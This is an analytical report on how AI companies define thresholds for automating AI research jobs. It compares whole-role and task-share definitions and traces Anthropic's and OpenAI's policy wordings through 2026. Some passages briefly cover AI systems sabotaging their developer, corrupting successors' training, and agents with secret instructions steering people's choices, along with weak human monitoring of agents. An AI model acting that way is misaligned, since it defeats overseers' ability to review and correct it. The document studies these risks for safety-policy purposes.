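# Whole-role and task-share definitions of automating an AI research job

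## What "fully automating" a researcher's job can mean

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems write capability thresholds into their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards or by publishing its case that the risks are acceptable. Some thresholds concern help with making weapons, while others concern AI research itself and can be defined by whether AI could do a particular job. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a threshold at AI that could "fully automate the work of" a researcher in an "entry-level, remote-only" job at the company.

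"Fully automate" can mean that AI does every task in the job, or that it does most of them. The choice of definition affects the trigger date, the date on which the threshold counts as crossed, because AI has progressed unevenly and can be far better than people at one part of research while still poor at another. If AI improved at the same rate across all of research, the difference would hardly matter, since AI would be able to do the last task soon after the rest.

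### Why developers watch research jobs

The main worry is a feedback loop, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge a company's research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software makes the loop quick because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Using historical estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged.

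Besides speeding up AI research, automation may deprive people of the opportunity and expertise to find faults in the work, because they take a smaller part in it. A system with unintended aims could then corrupt the training of its successors. Anthropic (2024) gave "rapid and unpredictable advances" as its reason for monitoring the ability to automate AI research, and also thought that automated AI research might give early warning of automated research in other fields.

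The tenfold figure describes what happens after full automation. Chan et al. concede that for the period before it, when people still do some of the tasks, nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the work. A threshold has to fall within that period or at its end, so its exact wording matters.

A job is an appealing yardstick for AI capability partly because the alternatives are rough proxies. Forecasters often extrapolate computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that these measures miss much of the difference between adjusting a small language model and coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A real job already includes such messy work. Employers also know roughly what they expect from a new hire, and seniority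 levels provide a scale of difficulty. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), newcomers carry out tasks that somebody else has specified, experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

Naming a system after a job can obscure what the system must do to qualify. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had created an "automated research intern", by which it meant AI that can do "well-defined research tasks" when a person directs it (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). This definition covers only research tasks, while a human intern also attends meetings, chases people for access and works out what the supervisor really wants. A system could meet OpenAI's definition without doing any of that other work.

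No one can test a whole job directly, either. A researcher at Epoch AI who tried to get AI agents to do his job proposed testing AI on real tasks from regular work. Judging whether AI can do the whole job is harder. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

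### Two definitions

A role is a job as an employer defines it, made up of many tasks. A task is a unit of work within the role that a manager can assign and judge separately. A residual task is one that still needs a person after AI has taken over the others.

Residual tasks exist because AI's abilities are jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. For example, in one test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In June 2026, however, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's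 GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

The range of research tasks that AI can do also changes over time. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether Claude or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The judge chose the AI's proposal in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the result does not show that Claude is better than researchers in general, but it does suggest that tasks now left to people may not stay with them for long.

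Both readings can be defined exactly for a role with n tasks. Each task i has a positive weight w_i, its share of the role, and the weights add up to 1. The variable a_i equals 1 if AI does task i to the required standard, and 0 otherwise.

Under the whole-role definition, the role counts as automated only when

a_i = 1 for every task i.

Under the task-share definition, it counts as automated when

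w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_n·a_n ≥ s,

where s is a stated share between 0 and 1, such as 0.8.

If every a_i is 1, the sum is 1, which is at least as large as any s. So for the same list of tasks and the same standard, the task-share threshold is never met later than the whole-role threshold, and it is met earlier whenever AI reaches the share s before every task is automated. The two definitions are identical when s is 1. When s is lower, a company using the task-share definition has to specify both s and the weights. The whole-role definition doesn't use weights, so a task that takes half an hour a week can keep the role from counting as automated just as a fourteen-hour task can. But it does depend on the task list. If the list omits a hard task, the role can count as automated while a person is still doing that task.

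### A junior researcher's week

In this hypothetical example, a junior researcher works 40 hours a week on ten tasks, and AI can do only the first five tasks in the table to the required standard. The hours are illustrative.

| Task | Hours | Share of the week | a_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 14 | 35% | 1 |
| Running jobs | 6 | 15% | 1 |
| Analysing results | 6 | 15% | 1 |
| Reading | 4 | 10% | 1 |
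| Writing up | 3 | 7.5% | 1 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 3 | 7.5% | 0 |
| Meetings | 2 | 5% | 0 |
| Code review | 1 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Requesting computing time | 0.5 | 1.25% | 0 |
| Gathering context from colleagues | 0.5 | 1.25% | 0 |

AI can do five of the role's ten tasks, which take 14 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 33 of its 40 hours. The role is therefore 82.5% automated when weighted by time, 50% automated when weighted by task count, and not automated under the whole-role definition.

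AI would therefore have reached a threshold of 80% of the work if the company weighted tasks by hours, but would still be far below it if the company counted each task equally. If AI then learned to choose the next experiment, its share would rise to 90% by time and 60% by count, but the whole-role definition would still not be met. That would require AI to also take part in meetings, review code, request computing time and find out from colleagues what nobody wrote down, even though the last two tasks together take only an hour a week.

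The share by count can also be higher than the share by time. If AI could do only the bottom five tasks, the share by count would still be 50%, but the share by time would be only 17.5%. Another weakness of counting tasks is that the result depends on how finely the work is divided. If "writing experiment code" is split into writing, debugging and testing, the original 50% becomes seven tasks out of twelve, or 58%, even though the AI and the job haven't changed and the share by time is still 82.5%.

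Choosing an experiment takes three hours, but a bad choice can waste the rest of the week, so weighting tasks by time may badly understate how much that choice matters. Suppose the employer gives it half of the total weight and divides the other half among the remaining nine tasks in proportion to their hours. AI that does the top five tasks then covers 44.6% of the role, even though the researcher and the AI are the same as before.

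### Quality, cost, supervision and use

Each 1 or 0 in the table also depends on several decisions. The first is how good the work has to be. Anthropic describes good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many staff there, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. So in late 2025, the junior researcher's "writing experiment code" task might have scored 1 if the code only had to work, and 0 if colleagues also had to be able to build on it. Changing that score from 1 to 0 lowers the share by time from 82.5% to 47.5%.

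Whether a job counts as fully automated also depends on reliability. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, as judged by a Claude model. Whether that counts as doing the task depends on the consequences of the other 24% of cases. A failed attempt at a speedup wastes an afternoon, while an undetected error in a result can mislead everyone who relies on it.

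Cost also matters, because an AI that matches a researcher at a thousand times the salary has the ability, but no employer would use it for routine work. Anthropic's later wording, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a cost limit, referring to substituting for research staff at costs "within a factor of 5".

The cost of running AI researchers affects the danger as well as the budget, because the feedback loop depends on running very many of them at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of text) a day, and that a researcher's working day takes about 500,000. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it needed ten thousand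 times as many tokens for the same work, there would be enough for only 2,000 researchers, no more than a large company's existing research staff.

The hardest decision is perhaps how much human supervision to allow. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The project could be called fully automated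 if setting the direction is the manager's job, but only partly automated if it is part of the research.

Epoch AI has proposed a scale that makes such judgements easier to state. Its levels are 0 (AI is not in use), 1 (marginal help), 2 (assistance), 3 (collaboration), 4 (AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves) and 5 (AI works alone or nearly so). Tasks at level 4 or above are called AI-led. If every AI-led task scores 1 in the table, the junior researcher's role might be 82.5% automated by time. If only level 5 tasks score 1, and AI runs jobs and reads papers at that level but needs supervision for the code, the analysis and the write-ups, the figure is 25%.

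If the researcher spends six hours a week checking the AI's output, that checking is an eleventh task that was not on the original list. Anthropic expects checking to become a serious constraint if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The remaining decision is whether a threshold refers to what AI can do or to what people actually have it do, which can differ widely. Anthropic's labour-market research distinguishes the tasks that language models could speed up from the smaller set that people hand over to them at work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes tests of ability and separate measures of use, such as how researchers spend their time and how many researchers a company employs.

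Whether to define automation by what AI can do or by the work it does depends on the danger being considered. Someone who steals a model gains all its abilities, however little its developer used them, so ability is the better basis for a threshold meant to prompt tighter security. But a feedback loop inside a company requires AI to actually do the work. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

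Use is also harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. It found that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

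## The threshold texts and which reading they support

Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and had reworded it four times by July 2026. The early wordings concerned one junior job, while the later ones concern either the company's entire research staff or how fast AI is improving, whoever does the work. Whether AI must do every task matters only for the parts about jobs. Anthropic relied on the part about speed when it declared the threshold met in November 2026.

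### October 2024: a job or a speed

Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, AI would cross the threshold if it could either fully automate the job of a remote, entry-level researcher at the company or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used to train AI with gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run a further factor of 3. These multiply to about 35-fold a year. Dramatic acceleration meant two years of such growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

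This half of the threshold doesn't depend on which tasks AI does. AI that only wrote code could meet it if slow coding had been holding research back. AI that did everything a junior researcher does could still miss it if computing power was the constraint.

The half of Anthropic's threshold about the job supports the whole-role definition, since a researcher whose work AI has "fully" automated has no tasks left. But in an appendix Anthropic added that it would assess this by "performance on representative tasks". A sample of tasks is weaker evidence than the definition requires. If the testers choose tasks that are easy to set and score, they will probably leave out work such as learning from colleagues what nobody wrote down. Anthropic also gave no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether a model had to succeed on all the sampled tasks or only most of them.

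Anthropic could rule out the threshold by showing that a model had not reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. So the safeguards were due when Anthropic could no longer show that AI couldn't do the whole job, which might be well before anyone could show that it could. This narrows the gap between the two definitions, because once a model does most of a junior researcher's tasks, it is hard to show that it can't do the whole job.

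### 2025: one junior job

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, split the threshold into AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the entry-level job, and AI R&D-5, dramatic acceleration. It dropped the phrase about representative tasks, which left AI R&D-4 as the plainest whole-role text in the series. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same wording in May.

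The split let Anthropic require different safeguards at each threshold. AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of measures to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. It also required an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least the stricter ASL-4 standard, which is meant to prevent theft by states, and Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case there too.

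The policy has a glossary, but Anthropic did not define "fully", "entry-level" or "remote-only" in it, so they have to carry their ordinary meanings.

"Fully" rules out an arrangement in which AI does most of the work and a person fills the gaps, but it doesn't obviously rule out a supervisor. A new human researcher has a manager who assigns tasks and reviews the results, and AI that needed about the same amount of direction could still be doing all of the junior researcher's own work. If the manager had to step in every hour, the manager would be doing part of the job. Anthropic gave no limit on supervision, so it's unclear whether the cases in between count as full automation.

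"Entry-level" work excludes deciding which problems a team should work on, hiring, and managing people. It includes writing code, running experiments that somebody else has outlined, analysing the results and writing them up. It is less clear whether it includes learning. Employers hire junior people partly for what they will be able to do in two years, and AI could match a new hire's output in the first month without improving as the new hire would. The phrase "the work of" an entry-level researcher most naturally means the output, which would make the threshold easier to meet.

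The "remote-only" limit excludes work that requires physical presence, such as handling hardware or sketching on a whiteboard with a colleague. Without it, software could not satisfy a whole-role definition for a job that included any physical work. The limit would exclude none of the ten tasks in the hypothetical junior researcher's week. A remote employee still joins video meetings, answers messages, reviews code and asks for computing time, so the small social and administrative obstacles to full automation remain.

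The words "at Anthropic" tie the threshold to junior jobs that change as AI takes over parts of them. If new researchers come to spend most of their time checking AI's output, then fully automating their work means automating the checking, and the threshold becomes harder to meet as AI approaches it. Anthropic set a baseline for dramatic acceleration, the growth rate of 2018 to 2024, but none for the job. It is therefore unclear whether AI had to match a junior researcher of 2024 or one whose work AI had already changed.

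In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this wording, partly on the basis of surveys of its own staff. It also published a sabotage risk report for the model. It had promised such a report, at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report covers much of the same material as the affirmative case, which was the main additional requirement for crossing AI R&D-4 because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic therefore supplied most of the additional safeguard without settling whether the job was automated. This approach works when the safeguard is a document, but it would be a much harder choice if the safeguard were a pause in development.

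### 2026: the whole research staff, or double the pace

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with two others. The first concerned sabotage and mentioned no job. It applied to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. The second concerned AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" of researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. As a working test, Anthropic would ask whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

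The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for dropping the junior researcher. Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one developer stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset at the move away from hard commitments.

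Two earlier statements partly explain why the threshold itself changed. In February, Anthropic admitted that automation of the job was becoming hard to rule out, and in a May 2025 changelog entry it explained that the dangers behind AI R&D-4 generally involved AI sabotaging the company from within rather than theft of the model. If sabotage is the danger, the share of a junior researcher's tasks that AI can do is only a rough guide to it. An AI system with wide access to the training code could do serious damage even if people still ran every meeting and chose every experiment. The sabotage threshold addresses that risk directly, and applying it doesn't require deciding what counts as automating a job.

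The threshold for automated research, compressing two years of progress into one, was still ambiguous. Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said in April that it meant the former, which is much harder to achieve. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3-fold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not achieve that, because progress also depends on computing power, which wouldn't increase just because researchers got more done.

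Version 3.1 also brought back a test based on jobs, on a far larger scale. Anthropic would now consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", within the cost limit of a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled, plausibly in large part because AI was automating research or engineering.

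The workforce test is the strictest whole-role wording that Anthropic has used. It includes the senior people who decide what to work on, whom "entry-level" had left out, so a model could do every task of every junior researcher and still fail. The word "substitute" loosens the requirement slightly. The company must be able to do without its human researchers, and without them AI wouldn't need to attend their meetings or ask them for undocumented information. The test also covers only two job titles, so Anthropic could meet it and still employ people to negotiate for computing power or run its data centres.

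The acceleration test, by contrast, supports neither definition. AI could pass it by doing 60% of the tasks, if those tasks had been slowing everything else, or fail it while doing 95%, if the last 5% held up the rest. Because meeting either test is enough, the threshold can be crossed while people still hold every research job.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) tightened the acceleration test in July, after two revisions that dealt mainly with other matters. Under the April wording, Anthropic compared the actual rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI were contributing little to research. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest pace Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

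Suppose the best pace in those earlier years was 9-fold a year. Computing power then becomes scarce, and progress without AI's help would fall to 3-fold a year, but AI's help keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because one year now brings what would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9). Under version 3.1 the threshold could count as met, even though AI is improving no faster than before. Under version 3.4 progress would also have to reach 81-fold a year (9 × 9). Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that a constant trend might just continue. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

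The safeguards had also become less definite. AI R&D-4 had named a security standard, but Anthropic now listed plans for this level of capability, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which it would use AI to search for signs of trouble. Some firmer commitments remained. For instance, version 3.0 required at least one outside reviewer if a risk report covered models above the threshold and had significant redactions. Anthropic also promised to delay development where necessary if it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow.

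### November 2026: the threshold is met

In its early assessments, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was probably right given the definition, but considered the bar very high.

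The position changed within about a week in November. On 2 November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration test (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company based this on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models, and had not concluded that any current model qualified. The company added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. This matters because, under a whole-role definition based on use, a role never counts as automated if company policy always keeps people in the process, however capable the AI becomes.

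Three days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and that the uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The lower part of that range is well short of a doubling, so even investigators with extensive access to the company could not be sure the condition was met.

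Two 2026 assessments suggest that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the findings with the July wording and concludes that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

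On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again. Zinner reports that the company had now "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this, because the July wording covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, and the original 2024 wording likewise covered growth that the company either "observed or projected".

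So the trigger date came without any finding that AI could do all of a researcher's job, at entry level or above. Anthropic had dropped the entry-level job from the policy nine months earlier, and the acceleration test doesn't depend on which tasks people still do. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the newest, so the workforce test remains the other way to meet the threshold.

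### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI also describes its progress in terms of jobs, but as goals. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces these goals to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the earlier target. The target covers well-defined research tasks done under human direction, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that some of them would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes the tasks, including that someone has already decided what each task is and what success looks like. It doesn't list what interns do or specify what share of that list AI has to cover.

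For this reason, OpenAI's definition falls short even of a task-share definition, which has to measure a share of some role. It uses a job title but defines only a kind of task. In the hypothetical junior researcher's week, a system that could only write experiment code might qualify, if it could handle pieces of code that take days. That system would do 35% of the job by time and 10% by number of tasks.

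Earlier descriptions sounded more ambitious. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported in March on plans for an "autonomous AI research intern" that would take on tasks of a few days. By September, "automated" had replaced "autonomous", and the definition included human direction. The change may mean little, since an intern who works autonomously on a task still gets the task from someone else, but it shows how much the job title leaves undefined.

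The 2028 goal is closer to a whole role. OpenAI drops the term "well-defined" and describes an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims that people intend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explains that such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That would require the judgement that separates experienced researchers from newcomers. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, envisions an even larger unit, "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI hasn't stated which of a researcher's tasks the system must do or how much supervision it may need. Human researchers have supervisors too, so "under human supervision" is compatible with the whole-role definition if the AI needs no more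 supervision than they do.

The figures that OpenAI published with the announcement show little about what the intern can replace. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person in the research organisation worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day. eWeek observes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the total. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the figures don't describe any particular job. OpenAI acknowledges that people still set the priorities and that agents need considerable steering on longer tasks.

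Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result, and that outsiders had no way to check it. The objection is fair, because OpenAI released data on usage and success rates but no pass mark that a system had to reach to count as an intern, so outsiders could not redo the assessment even with the same data. Gear Live also credits OpenAI with being open about where its agents fail, and suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before, which is close to Anthropic's acceleration test.

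Anthropic, too, writes its own definition, revises it and decides when it has been met. But it has let METR examine private evidence and, despite the redactions, publicly disagree about the timing. The two companies' incentives also differ. OpenAI has promised to reach a goal, so a loose definition would let it announce success sooner. Anthropic's threshold brings extra obligations, which a strict definition would delay. OpenAI's definition of its intern is loose and Anthropic's workforce test is strict, which fits these incentives but doesn't prove that they shaped either text.

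The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set the lower threshold for AI self-improvement at an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set one of their thresholds at AI that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

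## The case for requiring every task

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both describe complete automation as the point at which AI research no longer needs people. They use this point to track and forecast automation, not to decide when safeguards should start, but their work provides much of the case for a whole-role threshold and some of the evidence against it.

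### What complete automation demands

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines "handoff" as the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents inside the companies that build them. Under this definition from Apollo, handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization".

Complete handoff covers much more than a researcher's job. Direction means choosing research questions and experiments, and execution means doing the work, such as writing code or preparing training data. Review includes checking results and watching the agents for harmful behaviour. Authorisation means approving decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Companies leave these decisions to senior people. The agents must have both the ability and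 the authority to do all this. Handoff would be incomplete if a company's AI could run everything else but the chief executive still had to approve each new model.

Companies are much closer to this point in some respects than in others. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic adopted. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people review about 50 of them. But people still set the direction of research and make the most important decisions.

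The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has two milestones. An Automated Coder can do all the coding for a project trying to build human-level AI, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. This researcher can fully automate AI research, "making all human researchers obsolete".

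The project's footnotes turn these descriptions into tests of output that don't list tasks. AI counts as an Automated Coder if, using up to 5% of a present-day project's computing power, it would let the project remove all its human coders and still go as fast as one with human coders but no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to match, with 1% of the computing power, the research taste of a human staff who are all as good as the top researcher.

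The tests are easier to pass than "replacing" and "obsolete" suggest, because they compare an all-AI staff with an all-human staff that has no AI. In practice a company would compare an all-AI staff with a mixed one, and the mixed staff might be better. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, calls a very similar point "parity" and thinks people will probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks when AI reaches that point. So a company's AI could pass the AI Futures Project's test while the company still had good reasons to employ researchers.

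The tests do require AI to cover every necessary task, since an all-AI staff has nobody else to fill the gaps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, describes the Automated Coder as AI that can do "the full spectrum of tasks" alone. But AI could still pass the tests if it did some tasks slowly or badly and made up for it on the others. A whole-role definition that sets a standard for each task is stricter.

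### Why wait for the last task?

The main argument is that people limit the pace of research for as long as it needs them. A process can't run faster than its slowest step, and that step is increasingly a person's work. According to Anthropic figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Adding agents or making them faster wouldn't shorten that wait. Once research no longer needs people, every improvement in AI speeds up the whole process.

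Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated research workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. As long as some tasks still need people, the number of people doing them can't grow nearly that fast.

This is a good reason to treat the end of human involvement as important, but it doesn't show that the danger starts there. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could set off an explosion in AI progress, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, with people involved throughout.

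People who do part of the work can also see what is going on. A researcher who chooses the experiments knows what the company is trying to achieve, even if agents write all the code. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once agents set research priorities as well, staff may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing or why.

The evidence for this second benefit is weaker. Fifty transcripts a week is a tiny sample of what Anthropic's agents do. People may also approve whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants' AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose it 86% of the time. Human oversight could therefore become largely a formality well before AI takes over the last human task.

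Another argument for the whole-role definition is that it describes a definite state, while any percentage is arbitrary. In an earlier forecast, Cotra defined full automation as the point at which firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress by less than 25%, a number she calls "pretty arbitrary". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 99%, but it is hard to see what would change between 98% and 99%.

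The first time machines can keep a major sector of the economy going without any people, however slowly, will be a break with the past. Cotra points out that removing all the people from such a sector has always cut its output to zero. Tractors have made farming vastly more productive, but they would sit idle if nobody could work on a farm.

The whole-role definition is also less sensitive to how a company measures automation. In August 2026, Anthropic rated more than 90% of its AI research and development work at level 3 or above on Epoch AI's scale, where AI at least collaborates. It rated 26% at level 4 or above, where AI leads, and found none that AI did fully autonomously. With these results, a company using an 80% task-share threshold could say it had passed the threshold, was about a third of the way there, or hadn't started, depending on which level it counted as automated. It would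 not have met a whole-role threshold on any of these measures.

But requiring every task still leaves arbitrary choices in the definition. The AI Futures Project has to specify how much computing power the AI may use, and a 5% limit on compute is no less arbitrary than a 99% threshold for tasks. The project has also changed its speed requirement. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required a "superhuman coder" to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The Automated Coder, which later replaced it as the headline milestone, has a weaker efficiency requirement.

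Experts don't seem to agree on what complete automation would involve. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines outperforming people at "every possible task" was 2047. The median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 69 years later, in 2116. This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Perhaps the respondents thought jobs involved more than their tasks, or perhaps they hadn't thought much about either question.

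### The risk of a false alarm

If a threshold is too low, a company may cross it without much danger, and then ignore or revise it. This has already happened at Anthropic. Its first policy, in September 2023, called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities required the stronger safeguards.

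A threshold at 80% of coding might also have raised a false alarm. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company would have crossed the threshold about six months before it concluded that AI was dramatically accelerating its progress. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the safeguard. Six months' warning is useful if the safeguard takes that long to build, but six months is a long time to pause development.

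A strict definition doesn't protect a threshold from revision, though. Anthropic also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, despite its strict wording. Companies can revise a threshold because it comes too early, but also because it has become inconvenient or hard to assess.

### What "fully" implies

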